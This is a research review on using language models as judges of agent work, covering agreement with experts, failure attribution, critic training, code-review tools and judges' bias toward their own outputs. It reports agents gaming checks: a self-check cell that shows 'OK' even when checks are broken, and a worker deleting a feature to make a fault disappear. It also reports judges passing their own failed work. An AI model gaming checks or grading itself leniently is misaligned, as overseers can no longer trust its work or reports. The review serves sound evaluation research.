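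The judge wrongly flagged 1.8% of the criteria that a workbook had met. At that rate, if all 109 criteria applied and the errors were independent, a perfect workbook would have about an 86% chance of at least one false alarm. Poeltl and colleagues therefore pass a workbook that breaks a few criteria if its final numbers are correct. By their calculation, this rule passes a perfect workbook 95% of the time. It also passes some workbooks with real faults, so they treat the reported pass rate as an upper limit.

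Judge models agree less with human experts on work that requires more interpretation. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared a panel of three models with three financial analysts on 4,052 decisions about research reports. In *LexRubric* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and three legal experts graded answers to open-ended legal tasks.

| Work and decision | Judge agrees with experts | Experts agree with each other |
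|---|---|---|
| Professional files, with expected values stated | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Financial spreadsheets, with fixed house standards | 96.4% | – |
| Financial research reports, item by item | 84.8% | 81.1% |
| Open-ended legal answers, item by item | 79.4% | – |
| Professional work, overall preference | 66% | 71% |

The analysts agreed with the judge models slightly more often than with one another. This can happen when the analysts' verdicts vary and the judges' verdicts are close to the analysts' average. It doesn't show that the judges have more financial expertise than the analysts.

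Experts' agreement with a judge also depends on whether they grade the work independently or review the judge's grades. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders first wrote their own rubrics and scores for business cases. Their scores correlated at only 0.54 with the judge's, close to the agreement among the graders themselves. They later reviewed the automated grading and rated 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable. Experts may endorse a grade they would not have given independently, so endorsements can make a judge look more accurate than it is.

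### Conditions that go with high agreement

The studies in the table used different judges and different work, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from the criteria. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares criteria more directly, although it covers answers to cultural questions, not agent work. The same five judges and three people scored the same answers on task quality and on two subjective criteria. On task quality, the correlation between judges and people was 88% as high as the correlation among the people. On the subjective criteria, it was 58% and 66% as high.

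An Anthropic engineer tried to make the grading of web page design less subjective by having the judge score coherence, originality, technical craft and usability instead of deciding whether a page was beautiful. The judge also received examples with detailed scores. The engineer found that this brought its judgment closer to the engineer's. The worker received the criteria too, and they affected its designs in ways the engineer had not fully anticipated. For example, the phrase "museum quality" pushed the pages towards one particular look.

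Criteria for grading software can be more specific if whoever writes them examines the code first. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) compared rubrics a model wrote after searching the project with rubrics the same model wrote from the problem description alone. With access to the project, the model named particular files and functions, but without it, the model wrote criteria such as "touches the right code path", which a faulty change can easily satisfy. When the rubrics were used to choose the best of 16 attempts, those written without access gave a success rate 4.0 percentage points lower for one worker and 1.4 lower for another.

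Running the code also matters, because code can look right and still fail to reproduce an experiment. *PaperBench* has a cheaper version in which the judge reads the code but nobody runs it. For o1, scores on this version had a correlation of only 0.48 with scores on the full benchmark, where the judge also checks whether the code ran and produced the paper's results.

*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) reports that models graded student projects more harshly than teaching assistants did when the models had no record of the code being run. Seven models marked up to 56 projects out of 100, and all seven gave lower marks on average, by 6 to 48 points. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the teaching assistants' ordering most closely, with a correlation of 0.74, but its marks were 41 points lower on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 6 points lower,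 but its correlation was 0.46.

The missing record may not be the cause, because the comparison included no judges that had one, and the teaching assistants may have been generous. But the result shows that a judge can rank work roughly correctly and still give scores that are unusable with a fixed pass mark. Anthropic's system fails a stage whenever a score falls below its minimum, so its developer had to calibrate the scores as well as the ranking.

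A reference solution also helps, because the judge can compare the work with a known answer instead of solving the task itself. Singh and colleagues' criteria contain values from an expert's solution, and *PaperBench* gives its judge extra reference information for some papers. Neither study removed this information to measure its effect. The clearest evidence is still Zheng and colleagues' small trial, in which GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had a reference solution.

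Writing good criteria and reference solutions takes three to eight hours of expert time, or several weeks for a research paper. That makes sense for a benchmark that many developers will reuse, but for a single four-hour build, it could cost more than the build itself. In Anthropic's system, the worker and judge agree on the criteria, which is cheaper, but models write those criteria and may leave out something the user wanted.

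### Why work can pass its tests and still be rejected

Agreement on individual criteria doesn't show that the criteria cover everything that matters. In one of Poeltl and colleagues' tasks, a worker running on Claude Fable 5.1 answered all 130 questions about a company's finances correctly. But it had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year horizon in its workbook, which also broke when important inputs changed substantially. A test of the answers alone would have passed the workbook, even though an analyst would have had to repair it before reusing it.

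METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects for its *Research Update* (2025). On average, 38% of the attempts passed the tests that the projects' developers had written for their own solutions. METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found that none was ready to merge into the project's main code.

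Only four of those 15 attempts passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation. The agent's work on them was useful but unfinished. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing attempt, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers took on average to complete a task.

In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers from three software projects reviewed changes to their own projects. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes to accept. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems with automatic tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

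METR adjusted for this inconsistency by dividing the models' acceptance rates by the 68%. After the adjustment, acceptance was still about 24 percentage points below the test score on average, compared with 35 points before it, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. The tests rarely failed a valid change. Maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one of those problems.

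Some of the rejected changes had poor style or did not follow the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the original problem. A test checks the cases its author thought of, but a maintainer also has to consider whether others will be able to read and modify the code later.

The study does not show that the models were incapable of acceptable work. They had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a change after review. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

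Because of this gap, a developer who validates judges against test results alone can choose the worse one. Suppose that 100 changes pass the tests and maintainers would accept 50 of them. A judge that always agreed with the tests would appear to have no false positives, even though maintainers would reject half of the changes it passed. A judge that always agreed with the maintainers would reject those 50 changes and appear to have a false negative rate of 50%.

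Tests that the worker writes for itself are even weaker. In one financial model, Grok 4.6 added a cell meant to show "OK" only if every check had passed. The formula looked for the word "FAIL" and ignored cells containing error messages, so it showed "OK" even when a check was broken. Poeltl and colleagues found similar faults in dozens of workbooks from several agents. A judge has to inspect such checks before relying on them.

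Developers can avoid part of this problem by validating the judge on decisions from people who would have to use or maintain the work. Those decisions are also inconsistent, as the 68% acceptance rate for human changes shows, so one reviewer's verdict isn't a reliable label. METR asked reviewers to explain each rejection and estimate how close the change was to acceptable. On average, they rated the human changes about 90% of the way to acceptable. Much of the inconsistency was therefore about small final improvements, and disagreeing with a maintainer about those is a less serious error than passing a change that doesn't work.

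## Whether a judge finds the right fault and explains it

A judge can be right to reject a run and still give the wrong reason. This matters when the worker gets another attempt, because the worker will try to fix whatever fault the critique describes. It makes no difference on a leaderboard, which records only the verdict.

A good critique identifies real faults without inventing any, locates each one, puts the serious ones first, and is specific enough for the worker to act on. In the music program, "the record button switches on but captures nothing from the microphone" identifies a real fault and its location. "The audio features feel unfinished" is also true, but the worker would still have to find the fault.

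Finding serious faults can conflict with avoiding false claims. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compares two possible critiques of the same faulty program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other contains no errors but raises only two minor quibbles. The first is arguably more useful despite its mistake, so raters scored several qualities separately and also gave an overall score.

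How much a critique helps also depends on the worker receiving it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) tested critiques of written work and found that larger critic models did not reliably lead to greater improvements in the revised text. The same critique also helped some workers more than others. A critique could identify a real weakness but be too abstract for a particular worker to act on.

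### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Locating the fault in a failed run usually means finding the step where the failure began, which researchers call failure attribution. The judge receives the run's trajectory and names one decisive step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual scores. Step accuracy is the share of runs for which the judge names the correct step. Agent accuracy, used for systems with several agents, is the share for which it names the agent that made the mistake. Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because one agent may act many times in a run.

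Definitions of the decisive step vary. In *FALAT* (2026), a decisive error is one whose correction would have recovered the final outcome. *DeFA* (2026) uses a similar test, in which the judge checks whether a correct action was possible at each candidate step and whether taking it would have turned the failure into a success. In one example, an agent found a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent relied on this table when comparing two rankings at step 16, and the run gave a wrong final count at step 19. The judge blamed step 16, which matches the human label.

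*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first failure that a run never recovers from, which may come after the first mistake. The Who&When benchmark (2025) had marked an early failure in one run as the decisive one, but the coordinating agent recovered from it by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. The run became unrecoverable later, after an error involving an invented file path.

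Who&When tried three ways of prompting a judge to find a fault: showing it the whole record, going through the record one step at a time, and narrowing down the location by binary search. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes the resulting accuracy at identifying the faulty step as "miserable", even for the leading models of the time.

Barke and colleagues labelled 170 failed runs by hand, which took 62.5 hours, and built a system that gives the judge more evidence. The system writes checks based on the tool descriptions, any written policy and the run so far. The judge reads the run together with a list of the checks that failed. In one run, an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. One of the system's checks recounted the options in the tool's response and found that the number was wrong.

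The table shows step accuracy, with GPT-5 as the judge in the last two columns.

| Type of run | Median steps | Adapted Who&When method | Judge without added evidence | AgentRx, best setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 18.8% | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | – | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Tasks from two earlier collections | 10 | 32.6% | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 3 | 64.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |

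The paper's headline result is an average relative improvement of 75% over earlier work. But where figures exist for both, the judge without added evidence already did much better than the earlier method, and the full system added only 2 to 13 percentage points. The best setup also differed between rows of the results table. For cloud incidents, it was a checklist of questions about types of failure, without the failed checks. Accuracy on those incidents was high partly because they are short, since a random guess among three steps would be right a third of the time. On the web and file tasks, the judge's answers were on average 14 steps from the correct one.

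The judge also had trouble naming the type of failure. In a third of the retail failures, the user had not given the agent enough information. The judge classified none of these correctly, whether or not it was given the failed checks.

Failed checks can also lead the judge to the wrong fault. In one run, the coordinating agent wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and planned the rest of the work around it. The evidence highlighted a safety block at step 51, and the judge blamed that instead. A worker following this critique would have tried to avoid the block and would still not have had the PDF.

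Later methods trace how errors depend on one another. One of them, *FALAT*, then rechecks the steps around its first answer. With three different underlying models, it was more accurate on Who&When than two specialised methods. Researchers can also train a model to locate faults. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes one, AgenTracer, trained on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that such labels are expensive and often ambiguous, because choosing the decisive step may require expert knowledge of the task.

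### Judging progress at every step

A judge can also assess every step instead of looking for one decisive mistake. *OSWorld-Pro* divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which the worker can attempt only after completing the previous one. For each step, human annotators recorded which subgoal the worker was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether the step completed the subgoal.

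The table compares the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, with an independent human reviewer. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" so that the more common answer doesn't count for more.

| Decision at each step | Judge | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the worker was pursuing | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Whether the subgoal was feasible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
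| Whether the step made progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether the step completed the subgoal | 94.3 | 97.6 |

Over the whole run, the judge was nearly as good as the human reviewer at assessing what the worker had achieved, though it was much worse at identifying which steps had helped. It was right about whether the worker had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the reviewer. Its estimate of the share of subgoals completed in a run was off by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 4 for the reviewer.

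Progress and feasibility are also harder for people to agree on. If a step adds a function to a program but introduces a bug, a judge could reasonably say that it did or didn't make progress. More reasoning made the judge less accurate on feasibility. Annotators marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, while the judge marked 9.7% with no reasoning and 5.1% at the highest reasoning setting. A judge that thinks an impossible subgoal is feasible may criticise the worker for failing to achieve it.

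Labeling each step can reveal problems that an outcome verdict misses. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. The judge, at about 80 cents, is also far cheaper than human annotators, who needed 5 to 20 hours per task.

### Training a critic with planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code. They first paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. To make the bugs harder to find, the contractors also checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

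The contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They rated whether each critique caught the planted bug and covered all the serious problems, and whether it included invented bugs or trivial complaints. The team trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings and used its scores as the reward when training the critic.

Planting the bugs gave the raters something definite to look for. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests, and the team suspects this was because raters agreed less often about which critique was better.

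Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of ChatGPT's naturally occurring errors to human critiques in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also caught more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The reviewers wrote fewer comments than CriticGPT and sometimes didn't know the relevant software library.

But the critic also invented more bugs than the human reviewers did. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. To control this trade-off, the team generated 28 critiques for each piece of code and selected the one with the highest value of:

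reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which report more real bugs but also more invented ones. The team didn't know which setting would be best for improving ChatGPT, because testing each one would have required collecting a separate set of training data. When people edited the model's critiques, the edited versions were about as comprehensive as the originals but contained fewer invented bugs.

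CriticGPT also found faults in answers, mostly not about code, that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second rater gave a similarly low rating 6% of the time.

The code samples were short and came from single answers, so the experiment doesn't show how CriticGPT would handle a project with many files. The team also didn't test whether better critiques led to a better ChatGPT.

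### Deployed code reviewers

Automated code reviewers that companies now use can look beyond a single answer. Maja Trębacz, who worked on CriticGPT, also led OpenAI's work on a reviewer for pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) presents the reviewer as one of several safeguards against code that nobody has time to check thoroughly. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that the reviewer worked significantly better with access to the whole project than with the changed lines alone.

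OpenAI designed its code reviewer to avoid false alarms even if it missed more bugs, because developers stop trusting a reviewer that is often wrong. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's post, developers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

Anthropic's reviewer uses several agents to look for bugs, then checks the findings and ranks them by severity. InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the reviewer. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. The true error rate could be higher, since engineers can ignore a bad finding without marking it.

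*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by AI reviewers on public Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments led to code changes, depending on the tool, compared with 60% of valid human comments. These figures don't show how much the tools improved between the two studies, because a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing the code.

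Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives an example of how marking a review comment as resolved can mislead. A reviewer points out that a function accepts a quantity of −3, although it should reject zero and all negative numbers. The first fix rejects negative numbers, including −3, but still accepts zero. If the comment is marked as resolved at this point, that status is wrong until a later revision fixes the function completely, and it becomes wrong again when a change to another part of the code brings the fault back.

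Resolution rates can also understate how often developers accept comments. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found that developers had accepted the comment in 114 of them. In 112, the developer said the code was intentional, and in 67 the suggestion was incorrect. Most unresolved comments received no reply, so the reasons for ignoring them are unknown. The best predictor of resolution was whether the comment suggested replacement code. Developers can apply such suggestions directly on GitHub, so resolution may partly reflect convenience.

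Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, measured how well a coding agent revised code when it followed AI reviewers' comments. They turned 234 concerns raised by human reviewers into tests. Four AI tools reviewed the same pull requests, and the agent revised the code using each tool's comments. The revised code passed 32.1% of the tests after Claude Code's reviews, 24.8% after Devin's, 23.1% after PR-Agent's and 20.1% after Codex's. Claude Code and Devin each wrote about four times as many comments as Codex.

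Despite the low pass rates, two annotators judged 77 of a sample of 92 comments useful. The tools often found real problems, but not the ones that the human reviewers had raised.

A tool could also find the right problem but suggest the wrong repair. In one case, a database field limited text to 200 characters. The human reviewer recommended a field type without that limit, while Claude Code suggested raising the limit to 400 or documenting it. The revised code failed the test. But 82% of the tests check how the code is written rather than what it does, so some may reject a different but valid repair.

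### Whether a critique improves the next attempt

Some developers hope a judge's critiques will be useful even if its verdicts are unreliable. The best evidence on this comes from comparing workers' results with and without the critiques.

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 faults in 25 pull requests. Most broke a project's own rules, such as a ban on dependencies between certain parts of the code. Some workers reviewed the changes on their own. Others received either Copilot's comments or a commercial checker's findings, and those findings gave the location of each fault and the goal of the repair. The table shows how often the worker repaired every fault, kept the new feature and produced code that compiled.

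| Worker | No outside feedback | Copilot's comments | Checker's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 32% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | – | 93% |

Copilot's comments made no significant difference, while the checker's findings raised the success rate by a factor of about two or more. The checker, which Wynter's company makes, detected all the planted faults, and workers using it could make a second attempt. The results therefore show what accurate, specific feedback can achieve under favourable conditions. Copilot might do better with custom instructions listing each project's rules, which it did not have.

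Accurate but incomplete feedback can mislead a worker. In one pull request, four function calls needed the same correction, but the checker reported only one. In four of its five attempts, Haiku fixed only that call. Without the checker, it fixed all four every time.

A worker can also remove a fault by deleting the feature that contains it. Sonnet did this in 29 of 125 runs when the checker gave no warning about deleted files, and in two when it gave one. A judge that checks only whether the fault is gone would count these deletions as repairs.

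An unreliable critic can make the work worse. *ExecCritic* (2026) trained a critic to write tests for a worker that repairs software. The table gives the share of problems the worker solved. The figures for the untrained critic and for the original worker with the trained critic are calculated from differences the paper reports.

| Feedback | Original worker | Trained worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 68.3% |
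| Tests from the untrained critic | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Tests from the trained critic | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| The benchmark's reference tests | – | 77.6% |

Both workers did better with the trained critic's tests than with no feedback, but worse with the untrained critic's tests, so a developer can't assume that a weak critic is harmless.

Checking the critique before the worker sees it may help. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a second model challenges the reviewer's comments, and the worker changes nothing until the two models agree or reach five rounds. On one coding benchmark, this method had the highest pass rate of the six tested.

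A correct critique is no use if the worker ignores it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of solving 4,181 competition mathematics problems. In the first, a reviewer sent comments to a separate solver. In the second, three copies of the model discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it.

| | Separate reviewer | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that identified a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
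| Useful critiques that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repair rate after critique | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The less precise critics were more useful because the group acted on their correct warnings. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each comment lowered accuracy, but putting the comments directly into its working context closed part of the gap. The two designs differed in several other ways, so the experiment can't show exactly what caused the gap. An evaluator with reference answers also checked every submission, a check that developers usually can't arrange for open-ended work.

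These results give the hope some support, since the more successful design included critics whose warnings were wrong more than a third of the time. But in the same work, one model working alone, with repeated attempts and the evaluator's feedback, solved 78.8% of the problems, up from 57.4% on its first submission, so a reliable verdict helped even without a separate critic. None of these experiments varied the verdict's reliability while keeping the critique the same, so the hope remains largely untested.

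Workers may also respond to a critique without fixing the fault. In one example from *Seq@K* (2026), the feedback was that the worker should have declined an off-topic question about painting as a side job. Each revision answered the question again but recommended a different kind of painting work. In other cases, the worker addressed all the feedback but broke something that had been correct.

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) measures both problems in research reports. Its incorporation rate for feedback on content is the share of requested changes that the revision fully makes. Its break rate counts only the criteria that the previous draft at least partly met, and is the share of these on which the new draft scores lower. If a draft met 20 criteria and the revision scores lower on three of them, the break rate is 15%. A judge that rechecks only the faults it named in the last round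 would miss all three.

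## Do judges favour their own work, and does a different judge help?

Developers often use the same model as worker and judge. If the judge rates the work highly, there are three possible reasons. The work may be better than the alternatives. The judge may show self-preference, scoring its own output higher than the quality warrants. Or it may show self-attribution bias, rating the same work higher when the conversation presents it as the judge's own earlier turn.

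A judge's preference for its own work needs no correction if that work really is better. Self-attribution bias should disappear if the same model judges the work in a new conversation. Self-preference would remain, so the developer would need a different judge or a check that doesn't rely on a model's opinion.

### Separating self-preference from quality

Much of the current research builds on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), in which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to compare pairs of news summaries. In each pair, the judge had written one summary, and another model or a person had written the other. All three models tended to favour their own.

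Quality alone couldn't explain this. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, while GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60% chance of being better than GPT-4's. If the two judges agreed about quality, these figures would add up to 100%, but they add up to 130%. The actual scores for each pair of models also added up to more than 100%.

GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After further training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more strongly. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition causes the preference but said that the correlation does not prove it.

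Many later tests counted how often a judge chose its own answer, but a judge may do so because that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers to check when this preference was justified. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but much of this preference was justified because their answers were better. Judges still favoured some of their own incorrect answers, particularly on questions they were bad at.

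Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a problem with this test too. A model that gets a question wrong is probably also bad at judging answers to it, so it may choose a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge to choose again:

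self-preference = chance of choosing its own wrong answer − chance of choosing another model's wrong answer

The table gives some of their results. On the chat questions, "wrong" means that a panel of other models rated the answer worse than the alternative.

| Judge | Task | Chose its own wrong answer | Self-preference after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
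| Llama 4 Scout | Reading comprehension | 35.3% | +6.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Chat | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Chat | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Chat | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Chat | 43.5% | +22.9 points |

Llama 3.1 chose its own wrong answer a third of the time, but chose other models' wrong answers even more often. Of the three Qwen models shown, the largest chose its own worse answers least often but had the most self-preference after the correction.

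Roytburg and colleagues applied the correction to four earlier studies, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. In the introduction, they attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, but in the abstract they give the same number as the share found in the results that remained significant. The number of results that lost significance is therefore clearer evidence.

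Another approach is to compare only answers of similar quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two models score answers to 100 questions. They then paired answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They counted how often each of 20 judges chose its own answer regardless of which answer was shown first, and subtracted how often the judge did the same for a given answer when neither was its own.

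Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed little preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. The method depends on the two scoring models correctly identifying which answers are equally good. On a set of deliberately close cases, they agreed with human experts 79.8% of the time.

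### Self-preference with objective criteria

Self-preference persists even when judges grade against a rubric, which leaves less room for taste. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 judges on criteria that a program could check. On IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions, a criterion might be "no commas". On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, each criterion was a unit test, and the judge had to decide whether the code would pass it.

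They compared each judge's false positive rate on its own work with its rate on other models' work:

ratio = false positive rate on its own work / average false positive rate on unrelated models' work

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge is twice as likely to pass its own failed work as failed work from models outside its family. The table shows five of the judges on LiveCodeBench.

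| Judge | Failures passed in its own code | Failures passed in unrelated models' code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it made so few mistakes on other models' code. Gemma was almost perfectly impartial, but it passed about half of all failures. The ratio therefore needs to be read alongside the error rates.

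The results on IFEval were weaker. Eleven of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 2.53), based on just 7 false positives among 32 failures in its own work.

A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. To account for this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at LiveCodeBench tests that both GPT-5 and a comparison model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own, depending on the comparison model.

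GPT-5 could produce these false positives without recognising the code as its own. If it misunderstood a problem when it wrote the code, it may misunderstand the problem in the same way when it grades the code. Running the tests would have avoided the false positives whatever their cause, so a judge that can run code shouldn't have to guess whether the code works.

The team also examined three possible explanations:

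- **Length:** On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 0.9 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own outputs and 5.3 for the longest quarter. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on IFEval there was no clear trend.
- **Familiarity:** Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. If familiarity explained everything, the ratio would be 1 when all the texts were equally predictable. Among the most predictable outputs, it was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench and 1.03 on HealthBench, though it was 0.94 on IFEval. The judges' own outputs were rarely in the less predictable groups, so the figures for those groups are unreliable.
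- **Self-recognition:** On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. The gap was smaller on the other two benchmarks.

The self-recognition result fits the 2024 findings on news summaries, but it is also a correlation. The outputs that a judge recognises as its own may differ from the others in ways that affect grading.

Self-preference can also change a leaderboard. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a five-model majority did, after adjustment for its general leniency. HealthBench has no objective answers, and the majority could itself be wrong.

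### One answer ranked by several judges

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. The team compared the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven.

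The first column below shows where the other judges placed each model's answers on average, and the second shows where the model itself placed them. Both are calculated from the published win rates and biases.

| Model | Place given by other judges | Place given by itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
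| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. This includes the two Qwen models, whose answers were the weakest. Qwen3.8 ranked its own answer above a competitor's only 19% of the time, so a test that counted wins would have missed its self-preference.

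The differences in the last column can't be compared directly between models. The other judges already placed Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so Opus could move them up by only about one place, and it did so almost every time. GPT-5.6 Sol had much more room to move its own answers up.

Whether a judge appears to favour its own work can also depend on whether you compare scores or rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did. But it was even harsher on the competing answers, so it still ranked its own near the top. A developer who looked only at the scores might conclude that Terra was biased against itself.

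The bias was about the same, at 1.26 places, when the judges ranked answers without a rubric. In 200 simulated consultations, it was between 0.53 and 0.62 places and did not clearly change as the conversations got longer.

Ansari and colleagues had not completed their comparison with doctors' rankings, so it is unclear which judges were right. A model may, for example, rank thorough answers highly and also write thorough answers. It would then rank its own answers highly even if it applied the same standard to every model.

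### Work that appears as the judge's own turn

To measure self-attribution bias, researchers have to keep the work and the judge the same. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, changed only where the work appeared in the conversation. The model either produced and rated the work in a single turn, rated it in a later turn of the same conversation, or rated it in a fresh context where the user presented the work and asked for a rating.

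One of their experiments used patches (proposed code changes) that GPT-5 had written for real software problems. The projects' tests showed which patches were correct. GPT-5 then rated how likely each patch was to be correct, and the team used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated correct patches from incorrect ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

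| Where the patch appeared | GPT-5 rating its own patches | Claude Sonnet 4 rating the same patches |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | – |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Later turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |

GPT-5 put about 1 in 100 pairs in the wrong order when judging in a fresh context, and 11 in 100 when judging in the same turn. Most of the increase came from higher ratings for incorrect patches.

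The layout of the conversation wasn't enough to cause the problem, because Claude Sonnet 4 could still separate good patches from bad ones when they appeared as if it had written them. A developer who tested a judge only on other models' patches would therefore overestimate how well it would grade its own.

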